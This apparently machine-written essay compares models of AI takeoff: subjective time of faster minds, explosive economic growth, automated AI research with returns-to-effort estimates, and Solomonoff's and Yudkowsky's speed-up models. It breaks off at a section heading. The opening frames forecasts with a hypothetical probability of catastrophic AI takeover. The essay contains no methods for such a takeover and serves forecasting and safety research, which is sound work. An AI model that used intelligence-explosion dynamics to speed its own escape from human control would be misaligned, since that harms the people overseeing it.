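# Modelling the transition to advanced AI: faster minds versus faster economic growth

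## What can it mean for AI to make the world move faster?

Many people who forecast advanced AI expect it to make the world change faster. They model this in two ways. In models of faster minds, AI systems think more quickly than people do, so more thinking fits into each calendar year. In models of faster growth, the world's output grows and its technology advances more quickly, regardless of how fast any single mind thinks. Forecasters often shift between the two because in both, AI takes over much of the work, including the work of improving AI.

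The difference matters when a forecast has a date. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance to a catastrophic takeover by AI within the next 50 years. Spread evenly, that is a hazard rate of about 0.2% a year (the hazard rate is the chance of an event per unit of time, given that it has not yet happened). Now suppose the forecaster based this rate on the past, but the risk depends on how much thinking happens rather than how many years pass. If the next 50 years contain ten times as much thinking as 50 past years did, the same rate per unit of thinking gives a probability of $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. If they contain a thousand times as much, the takeover is almost certain.

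A forecast of "10% within 50 years" is incomplete unless we know whether the forecaster meant calendar years or some other measure of time. The forecaster may already have allowed for acceleration, though, and it is far from obvious that danger accumulates in proportion to the speed of thought.

### Time, speed and labour

Calendar time is the time ordinary clocks measure, and it is the same for humans and machines. A mind's subjective time is calendar time multiplied by the mind's speed relative to a human's. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, define the duration of an experience this way, as wall-clock time multiplied by the speed of computation. On their view, a computer that runs the same computation in half the time generates the same subjective experience. They were writing about minds that might be conscious, but the same calculation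 can measure how much thinking a system does even if it feels nothing.

A mind running at a constant $s$ times human speed has $s \times t$ of subjective time in a calendar period of length $t$. If the speed changes, the total is the sum of the subjective time at each speed. For example, if AI systems ran at human speed for the next 30 years and at 100 times human speed for the 20 years after that, the 50 calendar years would contain 30 + 2,000 = 2,030 subjective years, nearly all of them in the last 20 calendar years.

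Serial speed is how fast one mind gets through steps that must be done in order, such as the lines of a proof when each depends on the one before. Parallel labour is work that many minds do at once. Together, $N$ minds running at speed $s$ for $t$ calendar years supply $N \times s \times t$ worker-years of labour, but the longest chain of dependent steps they can finish is only $s \times t$ years long. Adding minds does not speed up the chain, even if they pass it from one to the next, because each mind works at the same speed.

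Models of AI research often track only the total labour of AI systems. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) writes this total as the computing power available to the systems multiplied by the efficiency with which they use it. He points out that a model in which gains in efficiency lead to further gains describes a "labour explosion" and leaves out any growth in intelligence. Such a model also doesn't specify how the labour divides between speed and numbers, since a few very fast minds can supply the same total as a great many slow ones. This division hardly matters for some tasks but matters more than the total for others.

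Doubling time is the calendar time in which a quantity, such as world output, doubles. At a steady growth rate $g$ it equals $\ln 2 / \ln(1+g)$. The International Monetary Fund expects the world economy to grow by 3.1% in 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). At that rate output doubles in about 23 years, and at the 2025 rate of 3.5% it doubles in about 20. The most recent doubling on record took about 19 years, from 2000 to 2019, according to Open Philanthropy, a funder of research. An older paper, the economist Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), uses a doubling time of about 15 years for the late twentieth century, which implies growth of about 4.7% a year, well above the present rate.

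### One calendar year, three kinds of speed-up

Take a single calendar year and speed up one thing at a time.

In the first case, one AI runs at 10 times human speed. In one calendar year, it lives through 10 subjective years and does 10 worker-years of labour. It can also finish a chain of reasoning that would take a person a decade, if no step has to wait for the outside world.

In the next case, minds still run at human speed, but the economy doubles within a year. Today's economy takes about 23 years to grow by the same proportion. People would live through only one year, but by the end of it they would have about 23 years' worth of new factories, goods and income.

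In the final case, 1,000 AIs work at human speed for a year. They do 1,000 worker-years of labour, a hundred times as much as the single fast AI, but they can't finish any sequence of dependent steps that would take more than a year at human speed.

Whether the fast AI or the crowd of 1,000 finishes a project first depends on how well the work divides. If a project has ten steps, each of which takes a person a year and needs the result of the step before, the fast AI finishes it in one calendar year and the crowd takes ten. If it has 1,000 separate pieces, each a year's work for one person, the crowd finishes in a year and the fast AI takes a century. Real research projects mix both kinds of work, and crowds lose some of their advantage even on work that divides well. Ord notes that twice as many researchers working at the same time are less than twice as productive, because they duplicate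 one another's work and have to coordinate.

A hundred AIs working at 10 times human speed would also supply 1,000 worker-years in one year, and in that time could complete a series of steps, each depending on the last, that would take humans ten years. So we can't infer much about when any particular result would arrive from a claim that AI will do "a thousand years of work in one year".

### The feedback loop

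People expect a large speedup from AI, and not just a modest gain from better tools, because of a feedback loop that the statistician I. J. Good described in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design still better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

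Good's argument contains no clock. It implies a sequence, in which a first AI builds a second and the second builds a third, but the steps might take hours or decades. Ord calls the calendar time for one trip round the loop the generation time, and takes care to separate it from the doubling time of capability, which also depends on how much each trip achieves:

$$\text{doubling time} = \frac{\text{generation time}}{\log_2(\text{capability after} / \text{capability before})}$$

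A loop that takes six months and doubles capability has the same doubling time as one that takes a year and quadruples it. The overall trend is the same, but with the six-month loop people get two chances a year to examine a new system before it starts on its successor, instead of one with the year-long loop.

Good's idea is now also called "the singularity", which has added to the confusion. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg counts at least nine meanings of the term in the literature. One is accelerating change, in which technology grows exponentially or faster and the economy and society change with it. Another is the intelligence explosion, in which smarter systems improve themselves. A third is a horizon past which prediction fails. Sandberg observes that writers often combine elements that are likely, but not certain, to occur in parallel. He also separates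 singularities by the timescale on which they would unfold, which might be that of computers, hardware development, human life or history. This is the distinction a dated forecast needs, though it is easy to overlook.

### Four measures of how much happens in a year

There is no agreed unit for how much "happens". People arguing about AI use four candidates, which can give very different readings for the same year.

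The simplest measure is calendar time, in which every year counts the same. It is the right unit for anything that runs on a fixed schedule, such as a four-year term of office, which lasts four years however fast AI systems think. Calendar dates also let people check a forecast afterwards.

Subjective time is useful for asking how far a line of thought could get before some deadline. Its weakness is that humans and machines would no longer share one figure. If AIs think at 10 times human speed, a calendar year is ten subjective years for them and one for humans. A total of subjective years is also ambiguous, because "ten times as much thinking" could mean that each mind runs ten times as fast or that there are ten times as many minds. For this reason, Bostrom and Shulman treat the number of copies and the duration of each copy's experience as separate ways of having more experience. Population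 growth has multiplied the amount of thinking done in a year many times over without making anyone's brain run faster, so the past offers some evidence about the effects of more minds but very little about the effects of faster ones.

Writers also use the word "subjective" to measure technological progress. Scott Alexander, in *My AI Opinions*, asks how long it will take to get from human-level AI to an AI that could advance technology by "a subjective century in one year" if it controlled resources such as laboratories and factories. Such an AI, invented in 2030, could by 2031 produce technology that feels typical of 2130. This is a progress multiplier of 100, meaning that one calendar year brings a hundred years of progress at the earlier human pace. No mind has to experience a century for this to happen, since a very large number of human-speed AIs might achieve it if the work could be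 divided well enough. Conversely, very fast minds might think for a thousand subjective years and achieve much less because they had to wait for experiments.

The third candidate is the economic doubling, which the AI researcher Paul Christiano recommends for dating technological change. In his essay *Hyperbolic growth*, he points out that someone in the distant past could have predicted the industrial revolution fairly well by noticing that the economy doubled every 4,000 years and guessing "a few doublings from now". He applies the same method to the present and expects that after a few more doublings, or roughly 20 to 80 years, the world economy will be doubling every few years. The unit is appealing because economists can estimate it, at least roughly, for any period.

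However, measuring change by doublings of world product ranks past periods in a strange order. In one of Hanson's fits to the long-run data, world product doubled 8.7 times during nearly two million years of hunting and gathering, and 7.5 times during the roughly 6,400 years of farming that followed. By this measure, about as much happened in each period. That is reasonable as a description of growth in human productive power, but it seems a poor guide to how many rulers were overthrown or cities sacked, which doublings are not defined to measure.

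The last candidate is the number of good decisions made. This makes some sense, because wars, treaties, laws and product launches all result from decisions, and thinking that never leads to one changes little. If a population as large as today's thought 100 times faster than we do, but each member made only one decision per calendar century, their world would be moving fast by the subjective measure, yet an outside observer would see almost nothing happen.

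Nobody keeps a statistical series of good decisions, and it is hard to see how anyone could, since a family's choice of car and a cabinet's choice to mobilise an army would each count as one decision. More people, or more AIs, will make more decisions in total, but they may not make more large strategic ones, because each of those would then need more parties to agree. If faster minds could also settle such questions faster, serial speed would matter. This is one reason why disputes over this measure tend to turn back into disputes about how fast AI systems will think.

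### Two models, two questions

Mixing the measures produces purely verbal disagreements. AI Impacts, a research group, records two definitions of "slow takeoff", where takeoff means the passage from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it. Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence*, calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, and moderate if it lasts months or years. Christiano calls it slow if world output completes a doubling over some four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. If output doubled over four years and again in the fifth, and the whole takeoff fell within those five years, it would be slow by Christiano's definition but moderate by Bostrom's, even though the two would agree about every event in it.

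Models of faster minds and models of faster growth can likewise both be right, because we use them to answer different questions. A model of faster minds can estimate how much planning, argument or design an AI could get through before an election two years away, while a growth model can estimate how much richer and better equipped the world will be by then. Neither estimate determines the other. If AIs run at 10 times human speed for a year while output grows by 3.1%, each AI gets ten subjective years, but the economy completes only about one twenty-third of a doubling. The economy could also double in a year with minds running at human speed, each getting one subjective year.

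Faster minds and faster economic growth can occur together, and the subjective doubling time relates the two. It is the time an economic doubling takes as a fast mind experiences it, calculated by multiplying the calendar doubling time by the mind's speed relative to a human's. If AIs run at 10 times human speed in an economy that doubles every year, each doubling takes them ten subjective years. At 100 times human speed, each doubling takes a hundred subjective years. Humans would find this economy's growth bewilderingly fast, but in the AIs' subjective time it would grow less than a quarter as fast as ours does today.

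## How do growth models make output accelerate?

World output takes about 23 years to double at the present rate. In most growth models it can't double much faster because the supply of workers grows slowly. A company can buy more machines whenever it has the money, but each machine needs someone to work it, and raising and training a person takes about two decades. Models in which output accelerates remove this limit. In some, machines take over the work, so the workforce grows as fast as factories can build them. In others, AI takes over research, so each improvement in technology adds to the supply of researchers.

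Explosive growth usually means that world output grows by more than 30% a year, about ten times today's rate. Growth is super-exponential if its percentage rate keeps rising, and singular if output in the model reaches infinity at a finite date. An economy that grows by 40% every year is explosive but not super-exponential. Some papers, however, use "explosive" for any super-exponential growth, even if it starts slowly.

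### Machines that do the work

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, starts from a standard model in which output depends on general technology, human labour, computers and all other capital. He then lets computers take human jobs once they are cheap enough. If computer prices fall steadily, output grows at the rate

$$g = \frac{g_T + h\,n + m\,p}{1-k-m}$$

Here $g_T$ is the growth rate of general technology, $n$ is the human population's growth rate, and $p$ is the rate at which computers get cheaper. The weights $h$, $m$ and $k$ measure how much output depends on human labour, computers and other capital. For instance, 1% more labour raises output by $h$%.

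Hanson sets $h$ at 0.25, $m$ at 0.02 and $k$ at 0.5. Population grows by 1.5% a year and technology by 1%, and computer prices halve every two years. Output then grows by 4.3% a year and doubles every 16 years. When computers can do any human job, the weight on human labour moves to computers, so $h$ falls to zero and $m$ rises to 0.27. Output now grows by 45% a year and doubles every 18 months.

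The fraction's numerator and denominator both contribute to the acceleration. The numerator rises from about 2.1% to 10.4% because falling computer prices now lower the cost of more than a quarter of production, instead of a fiftieth. The denominator, which represents reinvestment, falls from 0.48 to 0.23. Extra output funds machines that produce more output, and this feedback becomes roughly twice as strong once the machines no longer need workers.

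The result holds fairly well when the detailed assumptions change. If customers insist on human service in some jobs, so that human labour keeps a weight of 0.05, output doubles every 27 months instead of every 18. If computer prices halve every two and a half years instead of every two, output grows by about 37% a year.

In this model growth jumps to a higher rate and stays there, because Hanson chose assumptions that rule out super-exponential growth. He also tried a version in which technology improves with production experience, where tiny changes in a parameter greatly alter the outcome. Lowering the weight on human labour from 0.25 to 0.241 cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 the growth rate never settles. A model this sensitive can show that acceleration is possible, but it is little help in predicting when.

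In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) find that growth can be explosive even if technology stays fixed. In one of their models, the growth rate is proportional to $s/c^{0.7}$, where $s$ is the share of output that the economy invests and $c$ is the cost of an AI that does one person's work. They put $c$ at about \$15,000, using the price of chips and an estimate that the human brain performs the equivalent of $10^{15}$ operations a second. At that cost, growth passes 30% a year if the economy invests at least 20% of its output, which is normal for a Western country. If the brain performs $10^{16}$ operations a second, the cost is ten times higher and growth falls to about 6%. At the rate chip prices were falling when they wrote, the cost would return to \$15,000 in about eight years, but this estimate leaves out the cost of robot bodies.

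If the population doubled and everyone kept doing the same things, output would double but income per person would stay the same. AI workers, though, needn't consume what they make, so adding them could leave more for each human. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that people's consumption could rise a great deal without any new inventions, since giving everyone in a country the living standard of its wealthiest residents would usually multiply output many times over.

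### Robots that build robots

Much of the economy is physical, so the workforce can't grow faster than factories can build robots. *The Industrial Explosion*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, estimates how fast they could build them. It describes three overlapping stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, watching them through phones and sensors and advising them in real time, which might raise physical output about tenfold. Robots then replace the workers and build more robots. Eventually, very small machines take over, because small things are quicker to build.

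For the robot stage, Forethought starts from US manufacturing, which produced about \$2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with \$5.4 trillion of physical capital. If all that value were new capital, the stock would double in about two years, and better management by AI might cut this to a year or less.

Another estimate starts from a single humanoid robot, which costs about \$100,000. If it works day and night and is twice as productive as an average worker, it does about \$240,000 of work a year and pays for itself in five months. However, a robot population that doubled every five months would need new factories within weeks, and factories now take a year or two to build. After allowing for this and for cheap AI labour in the factories, Forethought again estimates a doubling time of roughly a year. Elsewhere it puts the initial doubling time at "a few years", which seems safer, since the world's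 robot population took six years to double most recently.

Growth would then accelerate as robots became cheaper to make. Forethought expects the number of robots to double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles, or three times if robots follow the learning curve of the whole economy. In that case, each doubling takes about 79% as long as the one before. Forethought also estimates that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power $10^{14}$ humanoid robots. Fewer than 100,000 exist now, so reaching that number would take about 30 doublings. If the first takes a year, all 30 take just under five years, and the last takes less than half a day.

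The end of that calculation is not very reliable. Nobody has measured a learning curve for robots, and Forethought itself treats days or weeks as the shortest possible doubling time, since fruit flies need days to double their numbers and rats about six weeks. But the end hardly affects the total. The first five doublings take about two-thirds of the five years, so the total depends mostly on how quickly people and machines can build the first few generations of factories. If the first doubling takes three years instead of one, the whole sequence takes nearly 15 years.

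### AI that does the research

Software has a faster loop than robots, because a developer can put a new AI system to work on its successor almost as soon as training ends. Economists describe research with the equation

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

In AI research, $A$ is software quality, for example how much useful work the software does with a given amount of computing power. $L$ is research labour and $\delta$ is a constant that sets the scale.

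The exponent $\lambda$ measures how much extra labour adds at a given moment. If $\lambda$ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, doubling their number raises the rate by only 41%, because they duplicate some of each other's work.

The exponent $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If $\beta$ is zero, a fixed team improves the software by the same percentage every year. If $\beta$ is 1, that percentage halves each time the software doubles in quality.

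While humans do the research, $L$ depends on hiring. Progress is steady when growth in the workforce offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and software then improves at $\lambda/\beta$ times the growth rate of $L$. The ratio $\lambda/\beta$ is known as the returns to research effort, $r$. We can estimate it from history by dividing the growth rate of software quality by the growth rate of research effort.

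Now suppose AI does all the research. With a fixed amount of computing power $C$, better software supplies proportionally more research labour, so $L = CA$. Substituting this gives

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta (CA)^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

Dividing by $A$ gives the growth rate, $\delta C^{\lambda} A^{\lambda-\beta}$. Everything now depends on whether $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$.

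If $\lambda$ is smaller than $\beta$, the growth rate falls as the software improves, and progress is slower than exponential. With $\lambda$ at 0.5 and $\beta$ at 1, for example, quality eventually grows with the square of time. If $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are equal, the growth rate is constant and growth is exponential. If $\lambda$ is larger, each doubling takes only $2^{-(\lambda-\beta)}$ times as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time and growth is singular. Since $r = \lambda/\beta$, these cases correspond to $r$ below 1, equal to 1 and above 1.

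### A worked example

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) averages estimates from three fields of AI research to set $\lambda$ at 1.40 and $\beta$ at 1.01 in this equation, a difference of 0.39. Each doubling of software quality then multiplies the growth rate by $2^{0.39}$, or about 1.31, so the next one takes about 76% as long. The growth rate rises tenfold after about 8.5 doublings ($\log_2(10)/0.39$), when software is roughly 370 times better than at the start.

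For the first doubling they use 4.5 months, an estimate of how quickly software improvements now double the efficiency of training. To avoid adding up half a doubling, they take nine:

$$4.5 \times \frac{1-0.76^{9}}{1-0.76} \approx 17 \text{ months}$$

We can check this by adding up the lengths of the doublings. They last about 4.5, 3.4, 2.6, 2.0, 1.5, 1.2, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 months, for a total of 17.3 months. Solving the equation exactly for when growth has risen tenfold gives 17.1 months, so Chan and colleagues' figure of about a year and a half is right on their assumptions. Once growth is ten times faster, a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

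If the doublings continued forever, they would take only 19 months in total. The model reaches infinity about two months after progress has sped up tenfold, so the tenfold speed-up is uncomfortably close to the point where the equation must fail. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that economists have tested such equations on growth of a few percent a year, and that real problems and hardware would prevent infinite progress.

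The value of $\lambda$ is also odd. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, when duplicated work should make it less than twice as fast. Perhaps some of the gains attributed to researchers came from the growth in computing power over the same years. If we keep the same $r$, the tenfold speed-up takes 23 months instead of 17 when $\lambda$ is 1, and 44 months when $\lambda$ is 0.5. Most of the published debate is about the ratio $r$, which determines whether progress accelerates in this model but not how soon.

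Even $r$ is uncertain. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compares a new estimate with several older ones:

| What improved | Central estimate of $r$ | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, mainly the computing power needed to run them | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Language models, the computing power needed to train them | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
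| Computer vision, separate estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only one of the ranges excludes values below 1. Chan and colleagues list reasons the estimates could be off in either direction. Computing power grew rapidly during the years the data cover, which probably makes $r$ look too high. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which makes $r$ look too low.

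### When the loops combine

An economy's growth can accelerate even if no single feedback loop is strong enough to cause acceleration by itself. For example, software and chip design might both add to the supply of AI researchers, with an $r$ of 0.6 in each. Neither field could sustain acceleration alone. But if AI does the research in both, better software speeds up chip design and better chips speed up software. In the simplest model, the returns add up to 1.2, which is above 1, so progress accelerates.

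Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, work out a general condition for explosive growth in an economy with many such connections. They count a technological loop, in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas. By "explosive" they mean super-exponential, so meeting the condition doesn't imply that output grows by 30% a year at any particular time.

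In Erdil and Besiroglu's version for the whole economy, the two loops add up, and growth accelerates if $r + d > 1$. Here $d$ measures returns to scale on everything the economy can build more of, including AI workers. If doubling all these inputs doubles output, $d$ is 1. For the productivity of the US economy as a whole, they use an $r$ of about 0.32. That is far too low for research to accelerate by itself, but growth still accelerates if $d$ is above 0.68. Trammell and Korinek similarly conclude, in a review of economic models of AI, that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically by itself, while automating research would speed up the change but might not produce it alone.

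In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues automate all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and the model reaches a singularity within six years. The 5% is surprisingly small, and it is probably the most useful part of the result, because it means AI doesn't have to take over most of the economy before the feedback loops start reinforcing one another. The six-year figure depends on the equation holding at growth rates no economy has ever had, and I see no reason to read it as a forecast.

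Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds that each loop in AI development could sustain acceleration alone: about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. The two chip loops are more likely to sustain acceleration, but they would probably take longer to get going because they depend on building things.

### Tasks that resist automation

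Many economists doubt that growth would accelerate this much because of Baumol's cost disease. As farming became more productive, food got cheaper and farming shrank as a share of the economy, while services, which improved more slowly, grew as a share. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) apply this to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, arguing that growth may be limited by whatever is essential and hard to improve, however good we become at everything else. If AI designs a thousand drugs a day but each needs a two-year trial, the trials limit how quickly new drugs reach patients.

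How much the tasks left to humans limit growth depends on how many there are and how badly the economy needs them. Erdil and Besiroglu consider a case in which AI supplies unlimited labour for 90% of tasks and humans still do the other 10%. All the human workers move to the remaining tasks, which therefore get ten times as much labour. With a middling assumption about how easily tasks substitute for one another, the abundance of everything else raises output another tenfold, so output rises a hundredfold. If this takes less than about 17 years, growth is explosive, even though humans still do a tenth of the tasks.

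The gain is much smaller under less favourable assumptions. If humans keep 25% of tasks and tasks are harder to substitute for one another, output rises only eightfold. Over 20 years that is about 11% a year, which is far faster than today's growth but not explosive. Erdil and Besiroglu think this could happen if AI systems prove so unreliable that people have to keep making the important decisions.

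The usual reply is that AI would soon automate the remaining tasks too. When tasks depend on one another, automating the last ones raises output the most, because it removes the final bottlenecks. If AI took over the same number of tasks each year, growth would start slowly and become extremely fast near the end. Growth would avoid becoming explosive only if the hard tasks took many decades to automate. For example, a ten-thousandfold rise in output over 80 years is only about 12% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that full automation could take more than 30 or 40 years from AI's first noticeable effect on the economy. Davidson and colleagues also find that bottlenecks don't overturn their result if automation advances fast enough.

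"Fast enough" is the crux, and Tadepalli tries to measure it for AI research. The research equation lumps together two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is the amount of work it gets from each unit of computing power on the tasks it can do. In Tadepalli's model, progress accelerates without more computing power or more human researchers only if

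$$\lambda\eta > \beta \quad\text{and}\quad \lambda\mu > (1-\sigma)\beta$$

When $A$ rises by 1%, efficiency rises by $\eta$% and the human-only share of tasks shrinks by $\mu$%. The elasticity $\sigma$ measures how easily one task substitutes for another. It lies between 0 and 1, and lower values mean worse bottlenecks.

Neither kind of progress can make up for a lack of the other. If only efficiency improves, AI does more and more of the work it can already do, but progress is still held up by the work that humans must do. If only capability improves, the same computing power has to cover more tasks, and the number of AI researchers it can support doesn't grow.

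Tadepalli estimates efficiency by dividing its recent growth rate by that of research effort, which gives the 1.07 in the table above. Capability is harder to estimate because nobody has a full list of research tasks, so Tadepalli uses the time horizons published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. An AI's time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the AI has a 50% chance of completing. Time horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. If research tasks vary in length as METR's test tasks do, each doubling lets AI do about 60% of the work that only humans could do before. After removing the part of this trend due to growing computing power, Tadepalli gets a return of 3.45, well above the 1 needed for acceleration.

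Tadepalli then draws 200,000 sets of inputs from the plausible ranges, and both conditions hold in 49% of them. The paper points out that this isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion, since the share depends on the chosen ranges. The more informative result is that efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of draws. If that is right, people who look for bottlenecks only in the tasks AI can't do yet may be looking in the wrong place. But the capability estimate depends on 96 test tasks having the same spread of lengths as real research, and such tests tend to lack long, vague projects. The model also leaves out the computing power that labs need for training and experiments.

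In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Jones (2025) studies the same problem across science more generally. He models the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much more a field would discover if AI became smarter, and proposes linking AI test scores to opportunities in particular fields. This seems better than looking for one answer for every field, because mathematicians and drug developers face very different delays.

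### Harder ideas, scarce resources and regulation

Ideas get harder to find, which the equation already includes through $\beta$, but it is unclear whether AI labour will grow fast enough to compensate. Erdil and Besiroglu consider it very unlikely that the difficulty of research alone would block explosive growth, because cheap AI workers could still expand output with no new technology. This argument supports the forecast for the economy as a whole, but not for a software-only intelligence explosion, which cannot use factories to keep growing and fails if $r$ is below 1.

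Software research might also run short of computing power for experiments. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, a software-driven explosion isn't possible if the experiments needed to find improvements grow in proportion to the largest training runs. They don't know whether experiments grow this way. Labs can already predict some results from very small trials, but these may miss improvements that work only at scale.

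For the wider economy, the scarce inputs are more likely to be land, energy and physical capital. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the sunlight reaching Earth carries about a thousand times as much energy as humanity uses, and that built-up land covers only about 1.5% of habitable land. This leaves room for output to grow nearly a hundredfold even if nobody learns to use resources more efficiently. Growth of 30% a year would use up that room in less than 18 years, so physical limits don't rule out explosive growth, but they might make it brief. As for capital, China has sustained growth of about 10% a year and reached about 15% in single years, so the 30% threshold for explosive growth is about twice the best precedent. I think this comparison is somewhat optimistic, since China was copying technologies that other countries had already developed.

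Governments could also slow growth by restricting large training runs, requiring human supervision in hospitals and courts, or limiting the data that developers can use. Erdil and Besiroglu expect such rules to delay growth without preventing it, because the economic and military rewards would tempt countries to abandon them and because training an AI of a given capability gets cheaper every year. They compare the situation to nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of weapons but not stopped it. They also point to England, which banned the export of industrial machinery and the emigration of skilled workers from the 1780s to the 1840s but failed to keep its technology at home. The English example tells us little about governments that want less growth in their own countries, because England wanted industrial growth and was trying to keep it from others.

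Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine counterarguments, including the possibility that official statistics would miss the growth. They find most of them unlikely to succeed, but put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at only about even. These judgments are consistent because the chance that at least one of several unlikely counterarguments succeeds can be large. They warn against treating the counterarguments as independent, however, since many depend on how easily tasks substitute for one another.

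### One fast worker or ten ordinary ones

All these models measure labour by its total amount, so one AI working at ten times human speed counts as ten workers. Chan and colleagues estimate the potential AI workforce in this way. They reckon that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about $10^{13}$ tokens (the word fragments that language models produce) a day. An AI uses about 500,000 tokens on research that takes a human a working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers, with an uncertainty range of 2 million to 200 million. The result would be the same whether 20 million AIs worked at human speed or 200,000 worked at 100 times human speed.

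A popular version of the intelligence explosion argument works only if cheaper thinking is also faster thinking, or if the work divides perfectly among researchers. Suppose a year of research halves the cost of running an AI researcher. According to the argument, the lab can now afford twice as much research, so the next halving takes six months, the one after that takes three, and the cost reaches zero two years after the start. But halving the cost only lets the lab run twice as many researchers. If the next improvement needs a year of steps that must happen in order, it still takes a year.

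Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, examines the effect of a limit on dividing up research work. In the standard equation, a lab can make progress as fast as it likes by adding enough researchers. Trammell finds this implausible because no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. They would have to design, install and test changes, usually several times over. He therefore caps the number of researchers who can work usefully at once, and the cap rises as the tools for dividing and coordinating research improve.

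If the ceiling rises at least as fast as the number of AI researchers, the standard result holds. If it rises more slowly but still faster than technology as a whole, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making growth accelerate indefinitely. Nobody yet knows which of these cases applies to AI research. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem and seeing when the extra agents stop helping.

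The equation also gives the wrong speed-up for fast minds when there is no ceiling. If everything in a laboratory, including the experiments, ran ten times as fast, ten years of progress would fit into one calendar year. But the equation represents this change as ten times as much labour, which multiplies progress by $10^{\lambda}$. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, progress is only about 3 times as fast. With Chan and colleagues' value of 1.40, it is 25 times as fast, which would mean getting 25 years of results from ten years of work.

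## How do models of faster minds work?

Growth models count only the total amount of labour. Models of faster minds start instead from how long each round of research takes.

In the simplest of them, the engineers who design computers are AIs running on those computers. Suppose they need two years to double computing speed. They then move onto the new machines, work twice as fast, and finish the next doubling in one year. The doubling after that takes six months, and the total is

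$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 4 \text{ years}$$

Ten doublings take just under four calendar years, by which time the computers are 1,024 times as fast and the AIs have worked for 20 subjective years. At four years, speed becomes infinite. Each doubling always takes two subjective years of research, and progress accelerates only because those years fit into less and less calendar time.

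The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky published a version of this argument in 1996. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) quotes its premise: "Computing speed doubles every two subjective years of work." Human engineers have always thought at the same speed, so a subjective year has always equalled a calendar year. The historical record therefore can't show whether computing speed depended on the amount of thinking or on something that takes calendar time, such as building factories.

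Robin Hanson, whose growth models appeared above, objected at once in a mailing-list reply, *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110* (Hanson, 1996). He asked for a reason to believe that computer power doubles every two subjective years, and added that computer power isn't the same as smartness. Yudkowsky (1998) agreed in *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument* that the scenario was implausible as it stood, because nothing justified extending the doublings forever. He had meant it to illustrate positive feedback. He also thought it too pessimistic, since it left out any growth in intelligence.

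### What Solomonoff's model contained

Chalmers and Ord both trace the shrinking series to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, but his own model was about numbers of researchers and not their speed. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years while humans do the research. Once there are as many AI computer scientists as human ones, the research community is twice as large, and the halving time falls to two years. He wrote this as two equations:

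$$\frac{dc}{dt} = Rx \qquad\qquad \frac{d \ln x}{dt} = Ac$$

Here $c$ is the size of the research community relative to the human one, and $x is the computing power a dollar buys. $R$ is annual spending on AI researchers, and $A$ is set so that a community of size 1 doubles $x$ every four years. As $x$ rises, each dollar buys more AI researchers, who then raise $x$ faster.

The community grows to infinite size in a finite time for any positive level of spending. If $R$ is 1, meaning that a year's spending at the starting price buys as much research capacity as all the human computer scientists have, this takes about four and a half years. With a tenth of the spending it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth it takes about 21 and a half, which is only about five times as long as when $R$ is 1.

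Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down, and predicted only that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. But the model also depends on the assumption that doubling the number of scientists doubles the rate of progress. In an afterthought, he suggested that a machine with $n$ times the capacity would be much more than $n$ times as productive, because its parts could share ideas in full detail while human scientists have to talk. Economists usually assume instead that extra researchers get in one another's way.

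### How small a speed-up is enough

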